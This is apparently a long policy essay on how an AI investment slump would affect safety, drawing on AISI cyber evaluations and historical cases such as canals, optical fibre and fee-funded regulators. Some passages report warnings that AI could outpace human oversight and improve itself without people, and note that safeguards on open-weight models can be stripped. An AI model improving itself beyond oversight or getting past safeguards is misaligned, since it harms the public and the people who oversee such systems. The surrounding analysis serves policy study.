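If investment fell, companies would probably cut training early. A developer can cancel a training run at short notice, whereas a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself, so its owner will try to keep it busy. One commenter on Remmelt's post pointed this out. Another described a possible cycle in which new models improve less, investors stop paying, and developers cut costs, so the next models improve even less.

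With fewer releases, testers would have longer to examine each model, and safety researchers, who are a long way behind, would have time to catch up. AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the British government about this gap on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The main points, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), were that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be good enough for much more capable systems. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings closer the point at which AI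 could improve itself without human involvement.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported AISI figures showing that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. If AI can complete a one-hour task today, in two years it would complete an eight-hour task at the eight-month rate, or a 28-hour task at a five-month rate. So a stall could make a big difference even if it only returned progress to its earlier pace.

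Extra time only helps if researchers can use it, though. Suppose that in a boom AI would reach some dangerous level in one year, and that safety researchers do 100 units of useful work a year. If a stall halves the speed of progress, the danger arrives in two years. If the researchers keep their funding, they will have done 200 units of work by then. If they lose half of it, they will have done 100, the same as in the boom. If they lose three-quarters, they will have done 50, and the world will be less prepared than if the boom had continued. A government that cut safety research in proportion to the slowdown would therefore get no extra safety work from the delay.

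This example overstates how much safety research can be done early, because some of it requires experiments on the newest models and can't start until they exist. It still shows why slower progress is a poor argument for cutting safety budgets.

### The claim that AI was oversold

Some sceptics would argue that the danger never existed. In their view, a bust would show that AI companies had exaggerated what their products could do, and that the people who feared those products had believed the companies' claims.

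The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists collected much of the evidence for the first half of this argument in 2025. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that 95% of companies got no return from their trials of generative AI. Atlassian, a software company, reported that 96% of companies had made no significant productivity gains. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American job market in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, expected AI to add only 1.1–1.6% to economic output over ten years. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist, thought society would benefit if the boom ended soon. A finance ministry could easily use these figures to argue for smaller safety budgets, although the article didn't call for them. The ministry might ask why it should pay people to find out whether AI could shut down a power station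 if AI can barely help an office.

These figures measured whether ordinary businesses made money from the AI of 2025, which depends on whether a tool is reliable, fits into existing work and costs less than the staff it replaces. A tool can fall far short of those standards and still be useful to a criminal, who may need a model to break into only one network in a hundred.

AI has also kept improving since Chatham House described a plateau, at least in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out only four months later, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they account for some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen since it began testing.

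The effects have started to appear outside the laboratory. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. According to Woollacott, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be because investigators have got better at recognising when AI was used.

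AISI is a testing body and benefits when ministers are worried, so it is fair to be sceptical of its results. But some of them concern models that anyone can download, so other researchers can check them. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much for AI companies, but it would not refute those results, because the models could easily still be good at hacking.

### Models that are already out

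A slump might not reduce the use of existing models. Remmelt accepted in the comments that a developer could stop expensive training and go on selling its current products while it waited for investors to return. Cheap surplus computing after a crash would make this easier, since computing makes up over half of the leading developers' costs, according to Remmelt.

Open-weight models are the clearest case of a danger that remains when investment falls. Their developers can't recall them, watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards, and users can remove many of those safeguards.

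In July 2026 AISI measured how far the best open-weight models were behind closed ones at hacking. It gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

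The institute then tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older, but it stopped well before the end. The network also lacked the defenders and alarms that a well-protected company would have.

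Together, these tests put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested only hacking, so the gap may differ for biology or other dangerous subjects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months in general ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in ability, but far behind in safety.

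If American companies released nothing better for a year and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, people could download models as capable as the best closed ones before the year was over. The closed models would no longer be getting more dangerous, but the same abilities would be available without the safeguards. AISI did warn that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026. Some open-weight developers might also stop giving their models away if they ran short of money.

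A slump would also give customers a reason to switch to cheaper Chinese models. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Chatham House expected American companies to raise their prices after a bust and concentrate on premium and government customers. Cheap Chinese models would then become standard in much of the world, particularly in poorer countries. Many law-abiding users would be better off, but the original developer can't monitor how people use the systems they would move to.

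American companies could create other risks by seeking government customers. Chatham House envisaged them shifting from chatbots and image generators towards autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. Military customers may test these systems carefully, but they usually keep the results secret, so independent evaluators would see less of what the companies were building. Chatham House also expected countries to find it harder to agree on international rules, with China concentrating on civilian uses and Western countries on military ones.

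Finally, developers can make progress without spending more. The computing power that goes into a model depends on how much a developer spends and on what computing costs, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount. Suppose training budgets fall by half, computing becomes a third cheaper and new algorithms need only half as much of it. Then

½ × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5

so the developer can still train the equivalent of a model 50% larger than before. These numbers are invented, and a deep enough cut would outweigh any likely gain in efficiency. But Remmelt worried about something similar. Researchers who no longer had to produce chatbots for impatient investors would have cheap chips and time to try new designs, and some of those designs might need much less computing and data.

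The table separates the risks that need new training from those that don't. The last column is a judgement about a two-year stall.

| Risk | Does it need new training? | Likely effect of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself without people | Yes | Arrives later |
| Sudden jumps in hacking or biological ability | Mostly, though better tools can get more out of an old model | Fewer of them |
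| Misuse of open-weight models | No | Grows as they catch up and spread |
| Misuse of closed models | No | Grows if companies cut monitoring |
| Mistakes by AI agents at work | No | Depends on how many customers stay |
| Military use | Partly | Grows if companies rely on defence contracts |

Testers could therefore spend less time on new closed models and more time testing open-weight ones, checking whether companies' safeguards still work, and helping hospitals and utilities prepare.

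### Airlines, factories and mines under financial strain

Companies in financial trouble may also become more careless. There are no accident statistics for AI developers that would settle this, but economists have studied the question in older industries.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's number of accidents in a year with its operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. It allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general changes from year to year. Airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents when their margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

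That estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers make airlines both safe and profitable. The link was strongest at small airlines. In separate data on near misses and other hazards, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reports from small airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, possibly because federal inspectors watched them more closely.

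However, Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers may be most tempted to skimp on safety when a small saving would let them hit a target. If so, an AI company just short of the figures it needs for its next funding round could be more of a worry than one known to be in trouble.

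The evidence on workplace accidents covers many more companies. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. Debt in earlier years predicted injuries, but debt in later years didn't, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt.

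Heavily indebted firms may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped renewing loans. Injuries rose at firms that had a lot of debt falling due.
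- During the 2000s the price of oil rose and then crashed. At workplaces that didn't produce oil but belonged to oil companies, injuries fell when the price was high and the parent company had more cash.

The three comparisons produced similar estimates. For the same increase in cash flow, injuries fell by 8.4% to 11.9%. Cohn and Wardlaw describe weaknesses in each comparison. The firms with debt falling due in the crisis already had different injury trends from the others, and the oil comparison rests on only 19 oil companies. But a flaw in one comparison is unlikely to produce the same result in all three.

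Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Their example is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans, which gives creditors more say over how a firm spends its money. This is relevant to AI because the industry has begun to borrow heavily.

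Evidence from mining gives some support to the opposite view, that booms are more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used three decades of world prices for 16 metals to study American mines. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. Higher prices make every hour of production more valuable, so mine operators are less willing to stop for training or repairs. But when the price rose for a different metal that the mine's parent company produced elsewhere, the mine had fewer injuries, because it could share in the extra cash and had no new reason to hurry.

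Rushing and being short of money both make companies less safe, and in these mines rushing mattered more. In a stall, the effect on safety would depend on the cause. If customers lost interest in AI, developers would have less money but also less reason to rush. If lenders pulled back while customers were still waiting, developers would be just as rushed and have much less money, which is probably the worst combination. A deliberate slowdown would reduce the rush and might leave companies with enough money to be careful.

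AI safety work has the features that made factory safety easy to cut. Its benefits come slowly, and few people outside the company can tell when it gets worse. Firms cut factory safety when money was short even though they bore much of the cost of injuries, through higher wages, insurance and lost working time. An AI developer bears a smaller share of the damage when a criminal misuses its model, so it has less reason to keep spending on safety.

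The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. The 5–12% increases in accidents are worth preventing but modest, and they come mostly from ordinary good and bad years. A stall could take away most of a young company's funding, and we can't tell from these studies what would happen then. They also counted fairly common accidents, whereas the main fear about AI is of rare and very large ones. Google and Microsoft have plenty of cash, like the large airlines whose safety Rose found was less affected by profits. But inspectors may have kept those airlines safe, and no American agency has similar powers over AI developers.

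### When a developer fails or changes hands

No leading AI developer has failed yet, so predictions about what would happen to its weights, safeguards and staff are partly guesswork. A commenter told Remmelt that venture investors often pay in instalments and can sometimes stop paying, so a developer could run out of money sooner than its announced funding suggests.

A sale is more likely than a closure, and even Remmelt agreed with the commenters that OpenAI would probably shrink or find a buyer. A rich buyer could guard the weights and keep monitoring the models, perhaps better than a developer that had been cutting costs for a year. The danger would be greatest just before the sale, when the developer still had millions of users but was losing the staff who watched for misuse. The buyer might also already have a safety team and decide it didn't need a second one.

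If nobody bought the whole company, its model weights would be among its most valuable assets. Weights are computer files that cost almost nothing to copy. If a closed model's weights leaked or went to a careless buyer, the model would become as uncontrollable as an open-weight one. Somebody would have to pay for security until the court had sold or deleted every copy, and creditors waiting to be repaid might resent the expense.

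One commenter expected researchers from failed developers to move elsewhere and remain influential, and safety researchers could do the same. But much of what a safety team knows concerns the weaknesses of its own company's models, such as which tricks get past the safeguards and which fixes didn't work. If the team left before anyone wrote this down, a buyer would have to learn it again while customers were still using the models.

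## What becomes of stranded infrastructure

A stall could also leave behind data centres that can't earn back what they cost to build, which economists call stranded infrastructure. If the government guaranteed the loans, it covers the loss from the same budget that pays AI safety testers. New owners usually get the equipment cheaply, and once computing power sells for a fraction of its cost, companies that regulators have never dealt with can afford to train and run powerful models.

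American states overbuilt canals in the 1830s, telecoms companies overbuilt optical fibre in the 1990s, and China appears to have overbuilt AI computing centres in 2023 and 2024.

### Canals, railways and state debt

New York's Erie Canal, finished in 1825, earned more than its builders expected. Other states, hoping for the same success, borrowed to build canals and railways and to set up banks. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) puts the states' total debt in 1841 at $198 million, a third of it for banks. In 1841 and 1842, eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted.

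Pennsylvania borrowed the most. It refused to raise taxes for its canals and paid the interest on old loans partly with new ones. In 1835 tolls brought in $684,357, while interest cost $1,169,455. The state kept borrowing until it defaulted in August 1842, owing more than $36 million. It introduced a property tax only after the default, and by 1845 the tax was raising $1.3 million a year, enough to start paying interest again.

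Indiana defaulted despite planning more carefully. In 1836 its legislature authorised $10 million of borrowing for canals and other works, when the state's entire budget was about $50,000 a year. For 1842, officials expected property taxes to pay about a third of the interest, with tolls and investment income covering most of the rest. They were confident because land values were rising and much more land would soon become taxable. But the average assessed value of an acre fell from $8.23 in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Banks also failed to pay for about $3.4 million of Indiana's bonds that they had bought on credit. The state raised its property tax to 0.4% of assessed value, which Wallis and colleagues describe as very high for the time, but still ran out of money.

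Taxpayers bore much of the loss. Although foreign creditors couldn't sue the states in federal court, *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English, 1996) found that most states eventually repaid in full, apparently because they wanted to be able to borrow again. However, five of the nine states that defaulted repudiated at least part of their debts, and Louisiana never paid interest on $21 million of bonds it had issued for three banks.

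The canals themselves lasted for decades. Pennsylvania's Main Line, a route of canals and railways between Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, cost more than $12 million (*Main Line of Public Works*, Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia). Under state ownership, taxpayers paid more than $1.5 million a year in interest on the canal debt, according to *The History Of Subventions From 1844 To 1873*. The Pennsylvania Railroad, a competitor, bought the route at auction in 1857 for $7.5 million (*Pennsylvania Canals*, Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission).

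Twelve states then wrote new constitutions between 1842 and 1852, and eleven restricted borrowing. Before a state could borrow, it had to name the purpose, raise a tax large enough to repay the loan and win a referendum on that tax. Indiana went further and banned state borrowing. Wallis, in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*, argues that the states wanted to end "taxless finance", in which taxpayers paid nothing unless a canal or bank failed. A government guarantee for an AI data centre is attractive for the same reason, since it costs taxpayers nothing at first, but it also leaves them liable if the project fails.

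Many of the states also barred themselves from owning shares in private companies. One delegate to Indiana's convention thought businessmen would always take advantage of the state if it became their partner. He compared the state to a goose and quoted a saying that "he was a fool who did not pluck her."

The borrowing rules seem to have partly worked. By 1880, debt had fallen by an average of $5 million in the states that adopted them and risen by $6 million in the others. But the adopting states began with much more debt and had more reason to be cautious. Much of the borrowing also moved to local governments, which owed an eighth as much as the states in 1840 and eight times as much in 1902.

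None of this involved a safety agency, so we can't tell from it how one would fare against bondholders, but the arithmetic for AI is still worrying. Suppose a government guaranteed $20 billion of data-centre loans, had to pay out a tenth of that, and borrowed the $2 billion at 5%. The interest would be $100 million a year, about what the British and American testing institutes cost together. Cutting the institutes would do little to help, but they would struggle to get an increase. A legislature could reduce this risk by copying the 1840s rule and setting money aside when it gave the guarantee.

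### Optical fibre after the telecoms crash

Private investors took most of the risk in the US fibre-optic boom. Dozens of companies laid nearly 40 million miles of optical fibre in the United States and spent about $90 billion in five years, according to *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002). Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9% of the world's fibre was in use. Better equipment added to the surplus. One strand could carry 625,000 phone calls at once in 1996, and by 2002 laboratories had raised that to 150 million. Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for one kind of line had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

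Some analysts thought the 9% figure exaggerated the waste, because companies lay spare fibre on purpose to avoid digging up the street again. TeleChoice, a consulting firm, looked at 22 major routes between American cities and found only four close to a glut. Fourteen were carrying their ideal amount of traffic or more. Other estimates made the surplus look even larger. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cited an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that a tenth of fibres carried traffic and that only a tenth of the channels in those fibres were in use. That would mean 1% of the potential capacity was in use, but most of the other 99% would have needed expensive new electronics before anyone could use it.

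The mathematician Odlyzko noted that the telecoms industry's total revenues were still growing during the crash. But long-distance fibre had grown much faster, about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. AI companies could face the same problem if their sales grew quickly but not quickly enough to pay for their data centres.

Shareholders, lenders and workers took the losses. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reports more than 60 telecoms bankruptcies by 2002, and Corning, the largest maker of fibre, laid off 12,000 people.

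Global Crossing, which ran undersea cables between 200 cities, filed for bankruptcy at the start of 2002. A Singapore company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the creditors received the rest, according to InternetNews' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal*. That price valued all the company's shares at about $407 million. Global Crossing said its network had cost more than $15 billion, while Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* put the cost at nearly $4 billion, based on the company's financial filings. The shares were therefore worth roughly 3% to 10% of what the network had cost to build.

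The sale also meant that American security officials had to assess a new owner from scratch. ST Telemedia originally planned to share the purchase with Hutchison, a Hong Kong company. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) reported that the Pentagon and the FBI feared Hutchison might have ties to the Chinese government. Hutchison withdrew in April 2003, according to Converge Digest. Four federal agencies then negotiated an agreement with ST Telemedia on how it would protect the network. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, took this agreement into account before approving the sale.

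Regulators could insist on this because Global Crossing held telecoms licences and the buyer was foreign. The United States has no comparable licence for running AI chips. An American start-up could buy thousands of them from a bankrupt data centre without any safety agency learning how it planned to use them.

Universities got some of the best bargains. National LambdaRail, a research network, took shape in 2001 and 2002, when carriers were desperate for income and willing to sell long-term rights to their fibre, according to CircleID. Its members paid nearly $100 million for more than 15,000 miles of fibre, Converge Digest reported. *Leveraging National LambdaRail* (Conrad and Sarjeant, 2005) describes how ten Florida universities built a 1,540-mile connecting network. Scientists used it to study hurricanes and to move huge data files from CERN.

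The Florida universities had failed to get money from the state legislature in the 1990s. When they had the chance to join the national network in late 2002, several got their executives' approval within three business days, before they knew how they would build their part or what it would cost. They correctly expected the opportunity to be brief. CircleID later quoted National LambdaRail's Tom West as saying unused fibre was coming back into use and growing scarcer.

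More than a decade after the crash, though, a lot of the old fibre was still dark, or unused, even as companies laid new cable to places the first boom had missed. But demand for the old fibre was growing. Between 2005 and 2011, the share of American research institutions that used dark fibre to reach their internet providers rose from 29% to 47%, and mobile phone companies were buying it to connect their masts.

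### China's idle computing centres

In China, public money went directly into AI. Local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. TechRadar reported that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Demand then fell short of expectations. Builders had worked in a hurry and set up many of the centres for training new models, but customers increasingly wanted computing for inference, which means running finished ones.

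AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. EMARKETER and TechRadar took the figure from the same investigation, so they are not independent confirmation. "Up to" also means the true share could be much lower. But the investigation also drew on contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, who described owners struggling to stay in business. It seems safe to say that the glut was real and that nobody outside China knew its size.

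Local governments probably bore part of the loss, since they had helped pay for the centres. Some tried to find new users. Sixth Tone, which compared the centres to dark fibre, reported that one in Zhengzhou, in central China, was giving local technology firms vouchers for free computing.

The central government has since tried to connect the surplus to customers, and it has kept building. In April 2026 it made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform that pools computing power from 31 provinces and regions and has more than 10,000 business users. Part of the aim is to connect western regions that have cheap wind and solar power to customers in the east. In October, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new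 industrial opportunities* (2026) reported new guidelines that again made the network a priority.

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (a measure of calculations per second) in June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies about 790 exaflops a year earlier, so China has since added far more capacity than it had when the reports of a glut appeared. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, was building AI data-centre parks that will each draw around a gigawatt of power. Either demand has caught up or the state has made the glut worse, but we can't tell which from capacity figures because they don't measure use.

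The national platform has one advantage over a bankruptcy sale for oversight, because officials can see who is using surplus computing if it passes through a single marketplace. But the same officials are promoting the platform, so they may not look very hard for reasons to turn customers away.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Canals and fibre could wait for new uses, but AI chips may not last long enough. Fortune (2026) reported that companies used to write off the cost of steel mills and rail tracks over 40 to 45 years. Hyperscalers write off AI chips over five or six, and critics say even that is too long. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks two to three years is more realistic. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that big technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

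A bankruptcy uses up much of the equipment's useful life. The table gives the share that would be left for the buyer if the equipment were one year old when its owner failed and the sale took two years, roughly as long as Global Crossing's.

| Asset | Useful life | Life left at three years old |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Main Line | About 65 years, until around 1900 | 95% |
| Rail track | 40–45 years | 93% |
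| Fibre from the 1990s boom | At least 12 years | 75% or more |
| AI chips, in their owners' accounts | 5–6 years | 40–50% |
| AI chips, in Burry's estimate | 2–3 years | None |

Technology companies disagree about how long their computing equipment stays useful. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a company filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, it blamed the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Nvidia says its customers get four to six years out of its chips, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that rental prices for Nvidia chips released in 2020 and 2022 had slumped by November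 2025.

A chip that has become unprofitable for its first owner may still be profitable for a second. Suppose a chip costs its first owner $10,000 a year in lost value and financing, plus $2,000 in electricity and upkeep. That owner loses money once the chip earns less than $12,000 a year. A second owner who bought it for almost nothing can keep running it until it earns less than $2,000 a year. Analysts at theCUBE Research expect something similar inside the big cloud companies, with chips that once trained the newest models moving to less demanding work.

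A stall might keep the chips in use longer, because companies would buy fewer new ones to replace them. The main exception is a stall caused by scarce electricity. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so owners would switch off the old ones first, and there might be no surplus to share.

The buildings and grid connections will outlast the chips, and a later owner could fill them with newer equipment. That would help whoever builds AI next, but not a tester who needs computing power during the stall.

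### Surplus computing for evaluations and public research

The United States already has a programme that could take over some surplus chips. The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Roll Call reported that the House science committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill to make it permanent. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, worries that only large companies will be able to afford advanced AI research and will do it "behind closed doors".

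University researchers would probably gain more from cheap chips than government testers would. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a secure testing facility needs at most 512 advanced chips, and Britain's AISI is already well supplied. Both countries' institutes are shorter of skilled staff than of computing power. Surplus chips would let outside researchers run the best open-weight models at scale, repeat the institutes' tests and try out new safeguards, all of which would still need doing in a slump. The chips wouldn't give anyone access to a company's closed models.

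Free chips can be expensive to run. If each one draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 512 chips would use about $500,000 of electricity a year. Ten thousand would use $9.8 million, nearly the whole regular budget of the American testing centre. A government that accepted a bankrupt company's data centre as a gift could easily end up with fewer testers, because the electricity bill would leave less money for staff.

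Renting would usually be safer than buying. National LambdaRail's members bought rights to use fibre that the carriers still owned. The research resource could similarly rent computing time at slump prices, on two- or three-year contracts, from data-centre owners whose machines would otherwise be idle. The owners would bear the risk of the chips becoming obsolete. Vouchers like Zhengzhou's are simpler still, though someone would have to check that they went to research that needed them.

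Either way, Congress would have to provide the money and authority before a crash. The Florida universities could act in three days because they were spending their own funds, and the fibre would still have been useful if they had taken a year. But AI chips would lose between a sixth and a half of their useful life in a year.

AI developers would also be looking for bargains. Remmelt quoted the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which expected falling chip prices to hurt investors but help start-ups. Some of those start-ups might be too small to be covered by the rules written during the boom. New York's safety law, for example, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company with cheap second-hand chips could train a powerful model long before it earned that much.

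Chips are also easier to lose track of than canals or cables, because a liquidator can take them out of their racks and sell them in small lots. A government that had guaranteed a data centre's loans would have some influence over where the chips went. It could require in the guarantee that, if the owner failed, any buyer of a large number of chips tell the testing institute who it was and whether it planned to train frontier models. This condition would be less demanding than the security agreement ST Telemedia had to accept, and the government would give up almost nothing by asking for it while lenders still wanted the guarantee.

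## What happened to fee-funded regulators when their industries shrank

Companies pay for the regulators of American nuclear power, British aviation and Alberta's oil and gas, and they used to pay for the regulator of America's savings lenders. All four industries have been through a slump since 2005, but none of the regulators ran out of money. The nuclear regulator lost more than a quarter of its staff over a decade. Taxpayers covered a large part of the British and Albertan regulators' costs in 2020. Congress eventually abolished the savings regulator, which still had enough money to cover more than a year's spending.

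| Regulator | Who normally pays | Before | After | Help from taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Companies with licences or applications, about 90% | $1.07 billion and almost 4,000 staff in 2010 | $863 million and 2,868 staff, proposed for 2021 | The remaining 10% or so, plus separate money for new reactor designs |
| US Office of Thrift Supervision | Savings lenders, with no tax money | $267 million in revenue in 2008 | $230 million in 2010, abolished in 2011 | None |
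| Alberta Energy Regulator | Oil and gas companies, the whole operating budget | Levy of C$226.5 million set for 2020/21 | Same total | C$113 million |
| Britain's Civil Aviation Authority | Mostly airlines, airports and other aviation businesses | 1,186 staff in 2019/20 | 1,175 staff in 2020/21 | £37 million in the first year |

These cases show three weaknesses of fee funding: the companies that pay can shrink, a regulator can come to rely on a single company, and a legislature can limit spending even when fees would cover it.

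### The reactors that nobody built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, charges reactor owners an annual fee and bills them by the hour for extra work, such as additional inspections after a reactor has performed badly. In 2017 the annual fee was $4,308,000 for each working reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The hourly rate was $263.

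The NRC's boom was also state-backed. In 2005 Congress approved tax incentives for nuclear power, and the NRC prepared for a rush of applications to build reactors. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Changes Planned to Budget Structure and Justification* (2017), from Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the NRC's budget grew by 59% between 2005 and 2010, from $669 million to more than $1 billion. The staff grew from about 3,100 to almost 4,000. By 2011 the rush clearly wasn't coming. Natural gas had become cheap, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan that year had revived fears about reactor safety.

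The NRC was slow to cut its budget as the industry shrank. It waited until June 2014 to start Project Aim, a plan to cut its budget and staff by 10% by 2020. In 2016 its budget was only about 6% below its 2010 level. The cuts then sped up. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Plans $728.5 Million in Fees for FY20* (2020) reported a budget of $855.6 million for 2020, down $55.4 million, or another 6%, in one year.

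The NRC's proposed budget for 2021 was $863.4 million, with 2,868 full-time posts (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). Compared with 2010, the budget had fallen by about 19% and the staff by about 28%, so the NRC had fewer people than before the boom began. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for new reactor designs, said the budget had fallen by more than 30% since the mid-2010s, about twice the drop in the official figures before adjusting for inflation.

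The NRC had fewer applications to review, so supporters of an AI levy could reasonably say it needed fewer people. But existing reactors accounted for 61% of the budget it requested for 2017, and it had new work to do on the lessons of Fukushima.

The NRC's income didn't automatically fall as the industry shrank, because the NRC sets its fees to recover a share of a budget that Congress has already approved. If 100 reactors pay $4.3 million each and ten close, the other 90 have to pay about $4.8 million each to raise the same amount. Their owners then have more reason to complain about the regulator's costs. The pressure on the budget comes through politics, which may be why it took years to arrive.

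Relying on fees can affect the type of work a regulator does as well as the amount. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that it makes it harder for the NRC to write broad new rules, do research in advance or train staff before an application arrives. No single company has asked for that work, so it is hard to bill anyone for it. The Alliance wants lower fees for the companies it supports, but its point applies well to AI. Writing tests for abilities that no model has yet is among the most useful things an AI tester can do, but no developer will have asked for it.

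Congress has used tax money to deal with part of this problem. The NRC's accounts for 2020 list $16 million for advanced reactors separately from its fee-based funds. GAO's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes a reduced hourly rate for companies seeking approval for advanced reactors. Both measures help a part of the industry that the government wants to promote. Favoured start-ups might get similar discounts on an AI levy, even though their models could still need a lot of testing.

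It is hard to tell from budgets and staff numbers whether the cuts made reactors less safe. GAO praised much of Project Aim, including its staffing plans and its training of employees for more than one job, according to Government Executive (2017). A planned reduction over several years probably did less damage than a sudden one would have.

### Fees that Congress still controls

Although companies pay most of its costs, the NRC can't set its own budget. It sends a request to the White House budget office, the president includes a figure in the federal budget, and Congress approves an amount. The NRC works out what to charge only after that. In 2016 Congress also limited what the NRC could spend on particular categories of work.

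A levy on those terms would do little to increase CAISSI's funding. Suppose Congress approved the $20 million a year in the House bill and told the centre to recover 90% of it from developers. Companies would pay $18 million that taxpayers would otherwise have paid, but the centre would still have $20 million. However much those companies were worth, the centre would have no more to spend unless Congress also gave up its yearly vote on the money.

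Many lawmakers would object, with some reason, to letting an agency set its own fees and spend the proceeds, because it can waste money and the companies have to pay. The Government Accountability Office found that Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensees were confused about how the commission planned to use its money. A change in how the commission reported its overheads had made them appear to jump.

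The companies also follow such questions more closely than anyone else does. GAO interviewed 13 people or groups from the industry for its review of the NRC's budget. It looked for others with an interest in the subject but found only one, a group representing scientists. Lawmakers deciding on a fee-funded budget are therefore likely to hear mostly from people who want it smaller.

### Who paid in 2020

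Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) was much more exposed to a sudden slump because about 40% of its income normally depends on how much flying there is. When the pandemic began, commercial traffic fell to about a tenth of its usual level. The CAA's *Annual Report & Accounts 2020/21* says regulatory income was about £38 million, or 44%, below budget. Total revenue fell 55% from the previous year, mostly because the CAA had received £134.2 million that year to bring home customers of Thomas Cook, a travel company that had collapsed.

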